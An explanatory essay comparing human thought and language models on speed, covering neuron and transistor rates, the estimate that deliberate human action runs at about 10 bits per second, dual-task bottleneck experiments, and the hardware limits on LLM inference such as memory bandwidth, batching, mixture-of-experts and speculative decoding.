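# Speed and memory in AI systems and human minds, and why they matter for capability

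## What it means for a machine to be faster than a person

Computers have done arithmetic faster than people since the 1940s. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also read and write faster. They go through a long document in seconds and draft pages of text before a typist could finish the first paragraph. They also take far more text into account at once than anyone can keep in mind. Human thought is slower, and deliberate thought seems to handle one thing at a time. Some writers infer that human thinking is a bottleneck, that machines can remove it, and that much will then speed up.

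Whether the inference holds depends partly on what "faster" means. People use the word for at least four different comparisons, and a machine can be faster than a person by one and slower by another.

### Some vocabulary

A kitchen with one cook and one oven might take an hour to deliver a cake after it is ordered. That hour is the kitchen's *latency*, the time from a request to its result. *Throughput* is the amount of work finished per unit of time over all jobs running at once. If the kitchen had ten cooks, each with the same kind of oven, its throughput would rise from one cake an hour to ten, but a customer who ordered a single cake would still wait an hour.

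The extra cooks help because the ten cakes do not depend on one another. Carrying out independent steps at the same time is called *parallel processing*. It helps less with a single cake, because one cook can make the icing while another beats the batter, but nobody can ice the cake before it is baked. Extra cooks cannot speed up a series of steps that each need the result of the one before. How fast those steps are finished depends on *serial speed*, the number of dependent steps a system completes per second, which a quicker oven would increase.

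A *token* is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. It is roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word page comes to about 400 tokens. The *weights* are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that hold its lasting knowledge. They are like the recipes a cook knows by heart. The *context window* is the text that a model can take into account at one time. It is like the kitchen counter where the order slips and recipe cards lie. A card that isn't on the counter has no effect on the dish unless the cook already knows the recipe.

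A *forward pass* is one run of an input through all the layers of a model. Each layer adds to the result of the one before, and the pass produces a single token. The next token requires another full pass. Because every token depends on the tokens before it, a model writes serially, although it does an enormous amount of arithmetic in parallel within each pass.

### Neurons against transistors

The most familiar argument for machine speed compares the components of brains and computers. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, popularised it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. He writes that neurons fire at a peak rate of about 200 times a second (200 Hz), while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second (2 GHz), ten million times as fast. Signals travel along axons, the fibres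 that connect neurons, at 120 metres a second or less, while the parts of a computer can exchange optical signals at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second. Bostrom argues that signal speed limits how large a system can be. For any two parts to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a brain has to fit into roughly a tenth of a cubic metre, whereas an electronic system could be as large as a dwarf planet.

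These figures are rules of thumb, and the one for neurons is especially loose. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, drove 92 fast-firing cells in slices of cortex surgically removed from patients to their maximum rates, which averaged 338 Hz. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, are much slower. *High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons* reports that they kept up with stimulation at 20 Hz but not at 50 or 100 Hz. The average over the whole brain is lower still. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates it at 0.1 to 1 Hz, largely because firing uses energy. He cites an estimate that if every neuron fired 1.8 times per second, the brain would need more energy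 than it normally gets. Dividing 2 GHz by these rates changes the "ten million" to anything from 6 million to 20 billion.

The figure of 120 metres a second is also an upper limit. *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain* (van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues, 2023) reports how long signals took to travel from one stimulated patch of cortex to another in 74 epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain. In adults, signals travelled along the long connections at about 3 to 6 metres a second, and the trip took some 25 milliseconds even in the age group where it was quickest. At 6 metres a second, a signal can go out and back within 10 milliseconds only over a distance of up to 3 centimetres, so the brain does far worse on Bostrom's test than his numbers imply.

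Light travels slowly relative to the speed of a processor. It covers 15 centimetres in one cycle of a 2 GHz clock, so it needs nearly 670 cycles to cross a hall 100 metres long. A signal in the brain takes 25 milliseconds to get from one region to another, which is five intervals between spikes at 200 Hz. A signal therefore takes more processor cycles to cross a large computer than it takes spike intervals to cross the brain.

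A bigger fault in the comparison is that it ignores how much happens in one cycle or one spike. A neuron receives signals from other cells through 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, and the brain has about 86 billion neurons running at once. Carlsmith puts the total at 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, that gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals through synapses every second. In the simplest model he considers, each signal counts as one arithmetic operation. A processor that does one operation per cycle does 2 × 10^9 per second, so on this count the brain does 5,000 to 500,000 times as many.

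Those numbers are too uncertain to rely on. Neuroscientists disagree about how much computation a synapse performs (one proposal that Carlsmith discusses assigns it 40 operations per spike for filtering alone), and Carlsmith describes his estimates as back-of-the-envelope calculations. He estimates that 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, but he doesn't rule out higher figures. Even the bottom of that range is thousands of times what a single stream of operations at 2 GHz provides.

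A machine's speed also depends on how many operations a task takes. A model that uses 100 billion weights on every token needs about 200 billion operations per token, because each weight enters into about one multiplication and one addition. A processor that did one operation per cycle at 2 GHz would spend 100 seconds on each token, or more than two minutes on each word, which is much slower than a person writing by hand.

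AI chips avoid this problem as the brain does, by performing many operations at once. The V100, an Nvidia chip that Carlsmith uses as an example, performs about 10^14 operations a second, or about 50,000 for every cycle of a 2 GHz clock. At that rate, 200 billion operations take 2 milliseconds. This assumes that the numbers reach the calculating units in time. Carlsmith warns that they often do not, and units without data sit idle, whatever their rated speed.

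Bostrom concludes that slow components force the brain to rely on parallel processing and prevent it from quickly doing any computation that needs a long chain of dependent steps. This is narrower and easier to defend than the claim that a machine would think ten million times faster than a person, which he did not make. He reasons that anything the brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred sequential operations, and perhaps only a few dozen. The measurements of van Blooijs and colleagues fit the lower figure, since a signal that takes 25 milliseconds to travel between distant brain regions can make only 40 such trips in a row in a second. Many important algorithms are hard to split into parallel parts, according to AI Impacts' reprint. On those algorithms, a fast clock gives a machine an advantage that the brain cannot match by using many neurons at once.

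### Four comparisons under one word

The comparison of neurons with transistors is speed *per component*. It matters to engineers, but nobody hands a task to a transistor.

Speed *per step of reasoning* is the time from one intermediate result to the next. A person adding up a restaurant bill takes a step for each digit carried, and a model that writes out its working takes at least one for each token. Steps per second are easy to count for both, but it is hard to show that the steps are equivalent. A token may be half of a long word or the number that determines the whole answer, and a single human step, such as seeing that a chess position is lost, may draw on years of practice.

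Speed *per finished task* runs from the request to a result that someone can use. A rough formula ties it to the speed of steps:

T = n × t + w

The time a task takes depends on the number of dependent steps, the time each step takes, and the time spent waiting for things outside the reasoning, such as an experiment or a colleague's reply. Suppose a machine's steps take a tenth as long as a person's, but it needs thirty times as many because it tries more dead ends. Without any waiting, the machine takes three times as long as the person. If both must also wait a week for a laboratory result, and the reasoning is short by comparison, their total times are nearly the same. The comparison is meaningful only if the results are equally good. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, illustrates this with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more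 cakes, or baking better ones. Bostrom's "speed superintelligence", a system that does what a human mind can do but much faster, improves only in the first way.

The remaining comparison is *per organisation running many copies*. Software can be copied quickly and exactly, so anyone with one working system and enough hardware can run thousands of copies. With c copies on separate tasks, output rises to c/T tasks per unit of time, while each task still takes T. A thought experiment in the same notes illustrates the difference. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the search. If the job were to find ten unrelated facts, ten people would do about as well as the one fast person.

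Organisations can also be slower than their members. When someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee may react within seconds, as any individual could. But the company's problem-solving, which put an employee there with instructions, may have taken months or years, as *Superintelligence 5* observes. Using copies of one program could shorten such delays but not eliminate them. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI system that synchronise their databases periodically, so that every copy has whatever any of them learned during the previous hour. That is very fast learning for a group of a billion, but a discovery made just after one update may still take an hour to reach another copy, however fast each copy runs.

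### Multiplying numbers and catching a ball

How a machine's speed compares with a person's depends on what is measured. To multiply two nine-digit numbers on paper, a person works out 81 products of single digits and then adds up the columns. At two seconds per product, the products alone take nearly three minutes, and any mistake spoils the result. A processor has a circuit for multiplication and finishes in a few cycles, or about 2 nanoseconds. That makes it about 80 billion times faster, a gap thousands of times larger than the difference in speed between its components and the brain's. People have no dedicated machinery for long multiplication, so they use the whole brain to work through it one digit at a time.

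A language model can lose most of this advantage. If it has no calculator and writes out its working over 300 tokens, at 200 billion operations per token, it uses 60 trillion operations to find a product that its hardware could compute with one instruction. The hardware's components are as fast as before, but the hardware finishes the task many orders of magnitude more slowly. The model may still be faster than the person with the pencil.

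A ball tossed across a room spends about a second in the air. In that time the catcher has to pick it out from the background, judge its path and bring a hand to the right place, all in a few dozen sequential steps. The catcher also has little time to react once the ball makes contact, and *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation* cites a figure of about 20 milliseconds for a touch on the hand to reach the cortex. Children do all this without noticing any effort. According to Bostrom, seeing feels easy because the brain has specialised circuits that unconsciously perform a massive amount of computation to rebuild a three-dimensional scene from the flat patterns on the two retinas.

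The same 2 GHz processor that was 80 billion times faster than a person at multiplication would probably miss the catch, because it runs only a single stream of operations. Carlsmith cites an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that the retina alone does the equivalent of about a billion calculations a second. Matching that would take half of the processor's cycles before it began to recognise the ball or move an arm.

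If a machine is too slow to catch a ball, adding more copies of it won't help. Suppose one machine needs two seconds to get from the camera picture to the movement of the arm. Ten thousand such machines will all miss, because each has to respond before the ball arrives, and copies add throughput without reducing latency. Engineers have built robots that catch balls by giving them fast cameras and hardware that works on many parts of the picture at once.

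## How fast people think, and why one thing at a time

A person catching a ball sees far more detail than the catch requires. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) tried to work out how much of what people sense affects what they do. They collected measurements, some of them 70 years old, of typing, speaking, gaming and memorising, and concluded that people do all these things at about 10 bits per second.

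### Ten bits per second

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each additional question doubles the number of possibilities the answers can distinguish, so 10 questions are enough for 1,024 (2^10) and 20 for about a million. Zheng and Meister base a first estimate of the speed of human thought on the game Twenty Questions. If a good guesser usually wins, the other player can choose among about a million things in the few seconds allowed. That is about 20 bits in a few seconds, or at most 10 bits per second.

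A predictable answer carries less than one bit. If a friend accepts nine invitations out of ten, her acceptance is hardly news, and her answers carry only 0.47 bits each on average. The general formula comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible answer, and the sum runs over all of them.

Predictability matters a great deal in Zheng and Meister's main example, a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 4.75 bits, and the typist would deliver almost 48 bits per second. But English is easy to predict. After "the typist copied the manuscr", almost nothing but an "i" can follow. Shannon estimated in 1951 that an English character carries only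 about 1 bit on average, so the sum becomes:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists seem to depend on this predictability, because they slow down sharply when copying random letters. In an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the authors also described the result by saying that a typist could produce any one of roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

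Zheng and Meister give figures for twelve activities, including these:

| Activity | Bits per second | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 | Choices among 2 to 10 lamps, divided by the reaction time |
| Typing English | 10 | 10 keystrokes a second at 1 bit each |
| Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded | 11.8 | 2^65 possible arrangements, inspected for 5.5 seconds |
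| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 | 2^226 possible orders, inspected for 12.74 seconds |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 | 7 to 9 letters for each stop of the eyes |
| Speaking | 39 | Recordings in 17 languages |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 | Drawings that people could name after half a second |

Blindfolded cube-solving and card memorising suggest that slow fingers are not the main limit. A blindfolded cube-solver studies the cube, then covers their eyes and solves it. Solvers tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, whereas they would spend most of their time turning it if that were the hard part. The need to hold the cube in memory doesn't seem to explain the rate either. Card memorisers must still remember the deck five minutes after they first see it, yet the record holder took it in faster than the cube-solver took in the cube. Both figures come from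 champions who had trained for years, so most people would score lower.

### A gigabit in, ten bits out

Zheng and Meister compare these rates with how fast the eye takes in information through its cones, the light-sensitive cells that people use in daylight. A cone's voltage ranges over about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, so it has about 100 distinguishable levels, and it can change about 20 times a second. A standard formula for noisy channels gives about 270 bits per second for each cone. With 6 million cones, one eye can take in about 1.6 gigabits per second. Dividing a round 1 gigabit per second by 10 bits per second gives 100 million, which they say may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

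The retina accounts for part of that ratio, because it compresses the picture before sending it to the brain. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, and even if each fires 50 times a second and carries 2 bits per spike, they transmit only 100 megabits per second. These figures are also capacities, which the eye reaches only with ideal input, so someone looking at a blank wall receives far less.

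Zheng and Meister also measure input and output by different rules. They count every distinguishable change in voltage at the eye, whether or not it is useful, but only the choice of key at the keyboard. A camera that reads number plates in a car park takes in millions of bits per second and puts out a few dozen per car, but nobody would call it slow because of that gap.

A neuron in the cortex that fires five times a second transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as a person typing. The brain has billions of neurons, and it is not obvious why it needs so many to produce so little output.

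### How far to trust the figure

The rates in the table differ by a factor of ten. Zheng and Meister treat this as agreement, which is reasonable when the ratio they want to explain is 100 million. A tenfold difference matters more when comparing a person with a machine.

Some of the spread in these estimates comes from how they are calculated. Zheng and Meister put speaking at 39 bits per second but listening at only 13. If both figures were calculated the same way, listeners would miss two thirds of what they hear. The listening figure assumes 160 words a minute, the recommended pace for narrating a presentation, and 1 bit per character. The speaking figure includes much of the redundancy of language, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge, so the true rate of speech is lower.

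Their figure for reading also looks too high. It assumes that the eyes take in 7 to 9 new letters at each stop of 200 to 250 milliseconds, or 336 to 540 words a minute. But Marc Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At 5 characters a word and 1 bit a character, that is 20 bits per second. Speed readers reach 700 words a minute, but they understand less of what they read.

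The rate for recognising objects comes from a 1956 experiment in which people saw 16 line drawings for half a second. Most could name two. If each name is a choice among 1,000 common nouns, it carries 10 bits, and two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. But people can keep working out what they saw after a picture disappears, so dividing by the viewing time probably overstates the rate.

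At least one figure is too low instead. Zheng and Meister give 7 bits per second as an upper estimate for the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling pieces together. They say a piece can land in up to 36 ways, which is 5.2 bits, and that the best players place 3 to 4 pieces a second. That makes 16 to 21 bits per second. They seem to have taken the logarithm of the number of possible placements per second, instead of multiplying the bits per piece by the number of pieces per second.

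With these adjustments, most of the activities fall between about 5 and 20 bits per second, so "about 10" is a fair summary of them, though not a universal constant.

None of these figures includes the unconscious signals that keep the typist upright in her chair. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, but that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would raise the estimate a great deal. In 2025, he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second*. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calculates that even a coarse description of the body's posture comes to about 465 bits per second. His company, Paradromics,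 makes brain implants and has a commercial interest in a high number.

The disagreement is about which actions count as different. Zheng and Meister count a difference only if it matters to the task. Hitting the wrong key changes the text, but hitting the right key after 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not. This rule works well for typing but less well for gymnastics, where a small change in the angle of an ankle may decide whether a gymnast falls off the beam. Zheng and Meister accept that a rate would be hard even to define for some activities, such as dancing.

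In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few choices a second, such as which face to turn next. Practised movements, the spinal cord, the sense of touch and the mechanics of the cube handle the rest. On this reading, 10 bits per second is the rate of high-level choices, and the body and the lower parts of the nervous system do much more work to carry them out. The 10-bit figure is still the relevant one for deliberate thought.

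Zheng and Meister answer several other objections in their review. They doubt that photographic memory exists, because people who had it would win every memory contest. One artist is famous for drawing whole cities after a helicopter flight. Even if he remembered 1,000 buildings from a 45-minute flight, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, he would have taken in only about 4 bits per second. They suggest that people who feel they see a whole scene in sharp detail stare at one letter on a page and count how many letters on either side they can still read.

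They also discuss unconscious processing, using an example of learning. Researchers raised kittens in a room with only vertical stripes, which reorganised part of the animals' visual cortex. This narrowed the range of angles the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40, a change that takes only about log₂(180/40), or 2 bits, to learn. The example is a good reply to the claim that the brain unconsciously stores everything it sees, but it doesn't address Sauerbrei's point about signals that control the body from moment to moment, such as those for balance.

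Another possibility is that thoughts run much faster than the mouth or hands can express them. Elon Musk has said he founded Neuralink, which develops brain implants, partly because he thinks fingers are too slow for communicating with computers. Zheng and Meister predict that he would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second and could just as well use a telephone. Existing implants can't show who is right, because their limits may lie in the electrodes and the decoding. One that decodes imagined handwriting reaches 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and one for speech reaches 62 words a minute. Jiang points out that all the estimates come from people using their bodies in the ordinary way, so the speed of any hidden stream of thought is still unknown.

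### Two tasks at once

People seem to think about one thing at a time, although 10 bits per second could in principle be divided among ten parallel trains of thought at 1 bit per second each. The main evidence for a single train of thought comes from experiments in which people do two simple tasks at almost the same time.

In a typical experiment, a participant hears a tone and says whether it is high or low. Shortly after the tone, a letter appears on a screen, and the participant presses the matching key. The experimenter varies the gap between tone and letter from about 50 milliseconds to about a second. When the gap is long, people respond to the letter about as fast as they would if it were the only task. As the gap shrinks, the response to the tone changes little, but the response to the letter slows, often by 300 milliseconds or more. Psychologists call this delay the *psychological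 refractory period*. It appears even though one task uses the ears and the voice and the other uses the eyes and a hand.

Harold Pashler set out the usual explanation in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (1994). Each task has three stages: perceiving the signal, choosing a response and carrying it out. People can perceive or move for one task while working on the other, but they can choose only one response at a time, a limit called the *central bottleneck*.

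The explanation makes a testable prediction. Suppose that perceiving takes 100 milliseconds and choosing takes 150, and that the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone. The participant has perceived the letter by 150 milliseconds but doesn't finish the choice about the tone until 250, so the choice about the letter has to wait 100 milliseconds. A fainter letter that takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive should not delay the response, because the extra time falls within that wait. A harder rule for choosing the letter's key should delay the response by the full extra time. Experiments generally show this pattern, which is why psychologists place the bottleneck at the choice rather than in perception or movement.

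Practice greatly shortens the delay. Mark Van Selst, Eric Ruthruff and James Johnston (1999), in *Can Practice Eliminate the Psychological Refractory Period Effect?*, trained six people for 36 sessions. The average delay fell from 353 milliseconds to about 40, and for one participant it disappeared. The remaining delay followed the pattern expected if one task has to wait for the other, which suggests that training mostly shortened the stages of processing and left the bottleneck in place.

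Other psychologists doubt that the brain has a fixed bottleneck. David Meyer and David Kieras argued in 1997 that people can make two choices at once but strategically delay the second response, because experimenters usually tell them to respond to the first task first. Eric Schumacher and colleagues (2001) supported this view in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* with an experiment that gave both tasks equal priority. After moderate practice, some participants did the two together almost as fast as either alone. Defenders of a structural limit reply that well-practised choices may take so little time that they rarely overlap, in which case the bottleneck would still exist but not show up in the response times.

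These experiments show that people normally make unpractised choices one at a time, which both sides accept. The experiments do not establish Zheng and Meister's stronger claim that central processing is strictly serial. The participants who avoided the delay had practised simple, fixed rules many times. Planning a trip or checking a proof involves new choices at almost every step, so there is little reason to expect that practice would let someone do both at once.

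Zheng and Meister give two more familiar examples. At a noisy party, people can follow only one conversation, although following them all would be more useful. The ears process many frequencies in parallel, but the brain selects one speaker before it has divided the sound into words. Chess players think under time pressure and would gain a great deal from examining several lines of play at once, yet even grandmasters consider moves one at a time.

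### Why the brain might work this way

Meister told Scientific American that the inability to have many thoughts at once is "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about". He said that if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second, the gap between the brain's input and output rates would be much smaller.

Zheng and Meister doubt the suggestion that thought is slow because the brain has to average over large numbers of noisy neurons. A single fibre of the optic nerve can signal the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond, and a single neuron in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as precisely as the monkey can. The brain also seems to have few spare copies of its neurons, since a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of the visual field.

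Psychologists have often said that tasks compete for a limited resource, without specifying it. The resource seems unlikely to be neurons. One simulated circuit reproduces many features of simple decisions with 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Zheng and Meister calculate that the human prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies, which can each fly, court and fight. But these counts may understate how many neurons flexible thought requires, because a circuit built for one decision is simpler than a system that can take on almost any task at short notice.

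People may also think about one thing at a time because of how nervous systems evolved. The first nervous systems probably steered small animals through water towards food and away from danger. An animal can move in only one direction at a time, so it had no need to follow several trails of scent at once. Human thought may have taken over the same machinery to move through ideas. As evidence, Zheng and Meister mention that parts of the cerebellum, which helps control movement, are also used in thinking, and that memory champions remember long lists by imagining a walk past the items.

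This account explains why single-track thought could have been good enough for a long time, but it is less clear why it lasted. An animal with one body can take only one escape route, but it still gains from comparing two at the same time. The authors also acknowledge that the account does not explain how the brain's circuits enforce the limit.

The body may also help explain why thought is slow, as distinct from why it is serial. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, but their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki, whose proposal Jiang discusses, suggests that muscles may set the pace, because the proteins that make them contract are much the same in all mammals and the brain has to time its commands to the muscles. Thinking far faster than the body could move would have been little use.

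Zheng and Meister themselves suggest that switching between tasks uses up much of the brain's capacity. Making a cup of tea involves 45 small subtasks, such as finding the kettle and checking the water level. A card memoriser switches every few tenths of a second between recognising a card, storing it and adding it to a story. For each subtask, the brain has to connect the right senses, memories and muscles, and the machinery for this might account for billions of neurons. In one version of the idea, which Zheng and Meister call very speculative, thousands of small modules in the prefrontal cortex each handle one kind of subtask. Most experiments cannot test this because they record the brain while an animal repeats one simple choice, such as moving a lever in one of a few directions. Zheng and Meister propose recording the brain during tasks that change as quickly as those of everyday life.

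## How fast language models run, and what limits them

A typist who copies 120 words a minute produces about 2.7 tokens a second. Commercial language models write around 100 tokens a second, and a few write more than 1,000. Models read prompts even faster than they write replies, because the two tasks put different demands on the hardware.

### Reading in parallel, writing in sequence

A model handles a request in two phases, first processing the whole prompt (*prefill*) and then writing the reply (*decode*).

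All the tokens in a prompt are available from the start, so the hardware can process them together. Each layer processes every token at once and passes the results to the next layer. Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, so it can process a 1,000-token prompt in 80 consecutive layer steps. Writing 1,000 tokens takes 80,000 steps, because each token needs its own forward pass through all 80 layers.

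During prefill, the model stores some intermediate results for every token in a *key-value cache*, so it doesn't have to process the prompt again for each new token. It adds to the cache as it generates text.

Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that prefill and decode have different limits. Prefill involves enough calculation to keep the calculating units busy, so their speed is usually the limit. Decode involves very little calculation for each token, so its speed depends on how fast the memory can supply data. Operators often run the two phases on separate servers.

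### The ceiling on writing speed

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per weight. The fast memory inside an ordinary AI chip holds only tens of megabytes, so the weights are stored in separate memory next to the chip. To write one token, the chip has to fetch every weight from that memory. Newly fetched weights overwrite earlier ones, so the chip must fetch them all again for the next token.

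This sets a ceiling on how fast a single user can receive text:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

The H100, an Nvidia chip common in data centres, can move 3,350 gigabytes a second from its memory. At 70 gigabytes per token, that gives about 48 tokens a second, or 21 milliseconds per token.

The arithmetic takes far less time. At two operations per weight, generating a token takes 140 billion operations, and the H100 can perform about 10^15 a second, so the arithmetic for each token takes 0.14 milliseconds. The calculating units are idle more than 99% of the time, and a chip with ten times as many would not generate tokens any faster.

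Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate the same limit for several chips and for weights of different sizes. For a 70-billion-weight model, the H100's limit is 24 tokens a second with two bytes per weight and 96 with half a byte. Storing weights in half a byte requires heavy rounding, but engineers have found ways to do this with little loss of accuracy. Patel and Singh consider the fourfold gain worth more than a new generation of hardware, since Nvidia needed two generations to raise its memory bandwidth by about as much.

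The formula overestimates speed because it ignores the time needed to read the key-value cache and coordinate the work. It still predicts well for small models. A good phone moves about 77 gigabytes a second, so it should run a model with 4 gigabytes of weights at 19 tokens a second at most. Patel and Singh report that current phones reach speeds in that range.

Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. According to Ma and Patterson, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

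### Many users at once

A chip that spends 21 milliseconds fetching weights and 0.14 milliseconds calculating has time to do more calculations with each weight. If 100 people are waiting for replies, it can use each weight for all 100 replies before moving on to the next, which engineers call *batching*. Each person still gets a token every 21 milliseconds, but the chip produces 4,800 tokens a second instead of 48.

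Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, expresses this as a formula for the time per token on one chip:

t = max(W/B, 2Nb/C)

W is the size of the weights in bytes, B the memory bandwidth, N the number of weights, b the number of users and C the number of operations the chip performs per second. The larger of the two terms determines the speed. In the example, fetching the weights takes longer than calculating until there are about 150 users, so extra users slow everyone down only beyond that point. Adding users never makes t smaller, so batching can't speed up any one reply.

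In practice, the memory fills up sooner, because each user's key-value cache needs space too, and an H100 with 80 gigabytes has only 10 left after loading these weights. Operators therefore spread a model over several chips. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) calculates the limits for Llama 3 70B on eight chips with short contexts. A single user could receive 486 tokens a second. If the operator filled the memory with users, about 1,100 of them would each receive 43 tokens a second, an eleventh of the speed. The system would then produce 48,000 tokens a second in total, giving the operator about a hundred times as many to sell.

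The speed a customer sees is partly a business decision. A service that generates 40 tokens a second may run on hardware that could generate them ten times as fast for a customer willing to pay for the extra speed.

### Several chips, or fewer weights

If eight H100s each hold an eighth of the weights, together they can fetch all the weights in an eighth of the time. That would raise the ceiling from 48 to about 380 tokens a second. But each chip then has only part of each layer's result, and the chips have to combine their parts before they can continue.

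Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer, or 320 for every token that Llama 3 70B writes. In his model, an exchange takes longer as the number of chips grows. With two-byte weights, the best possible speed is 234 tokens a second on 26 H100s, where each token takes about 1.6 milliseconds of fetching and 2.6 of exchanging. On 100 chips, the same formula gives only about 160 tokens a second, because the exchanges add more time than the faster fetching saves.

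Davies and colleagues are far more optimistic, calculating that 128 chips running the same model could generate 2,100 tokens a second. They assume smaller weights and somewhat faster memory, but the main difference is the network. They allow 1.5 microseconds for an exchange, whereas Erdil's formula gives about 8 microseconds for 26 chips and 20 for 128. Erdil's estimate is closer to what customers could buy when he made it. He reports that the fastest service for this model on Nvidia chips in 2024 ran at about 150 tokens a second. The higher estimate shows what might be possible with better networks.

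Another approach is to read fewer weights. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, much of each layer is split into blocks called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion per token. For a single user, this makes the maximum speed 3.6 times what it would be if the model read every weight.

Batching removes most of this advantage, because different users' tokens need different experts. For each token, Mixtral uses two of the eight experts in each layer. If the choices are random, Erdil's formula implies that the chip has to fetch 25% of the experts for one user, 68% for four users and 90% for eight. Each token still uses only two experts per layer, so the saving in arithmetic remains.

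The operator also has to keep all the experts in memory, including those that a given token doesn't need, which often takes many chips. *FLINT* (2026), which proposes a memory system that would need fewer chips, reports that communication and waiting take up 52 to 85% of the time per token in multi-chip systems when one to four requests run together. Arithmetic takes less than 2%. Much of the waiting happens because some experts get more work than others, and the rest of the system can't continue until the busiest ones finish.

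### Guessing ahead

Since a model reads faster than it writes, engineers can speed up its writing by having a small *draft model* guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, as if they were part of a prompt. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one with its own token. With a suitable rule for accepting guesses, the text is as good as if the large model had written every token itself.

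The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. If each has a chance *a* of being accepted and the draft model makes *k* guesses at a time, the average number of tokens per pass of the large model is:

(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

If the draft model guesses four tokens and each has an 80% chance of being accepted, each pass of the large model yields about 3.4 tokens on average. A draft model with one billion weights adds about 6% to the time, since it runs four times for each pass of the large one. The H100 in the example would go from 48 tokens a second to about 150, or to only about 88 if the chance were 50%. Predictable text therefore comes out faster, much as typists type English faster than random letters.

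The checks use calculating units that would otherwise sit idle. If serving many users in one batch already keeps those units busy, guessing ahead helps less.

### Weights that stay on the chip

Chip designers can also avoid fetching weights from separate memory by storing them on the chip itself, in memory called SRAM, which is much faster but takes up a lot of room. Cerebras, an American company, makes each of its chips from a whole wafer of silicon, the disc that other makers cut into dozens of chips. The company's *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that each wafer holds 44 gigabytes and that a large model's layers are spread over several wafers, so the weights never have to leave the chips.

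Patel and Singh put the bandwidth of such a wafer in the range of petabytes a second. At one petabyte a second, bandwidth would limit a model with 70 billion one-byte weights to about 14,000 tokens a second. In October 2024, Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, demonstrated Llama 3.1 70B running on Cerebras hardware at about 2,000 tokens a second. At that speed, other delays, such as passing results around the chip, probably matter more than memory bandwidth. Davies and colleagues conclude that hardware can give one user more than 2,000 tokens a second, but that reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms.

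The drawback is limited capacity, since a model with a trillion one-byte weights would need 23 wafers. Ma and Patterson consider SRAM alone insufficient, and note that Cerebras and its competitor Groq both had to add external memory as models grew. Cerebras's account of its 2026 service suggests that it can still keep a leading model's weights on its wafers if the customer pays for enough wafers.

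Amazon's Trainium3SR system uses a similar design, but only for the writing phase. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) describes how one type of chip reads the prompt and another, with SRAM and no separate memory, writes the reply. A full system has 512 gigabytes of SRAM and a bandwidth of 41 petabytes a second. Amazon says its programming model Ergo writes over 400 tokens a second on the older chip alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system. Customers have had limited access since 1 December, according to Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*.

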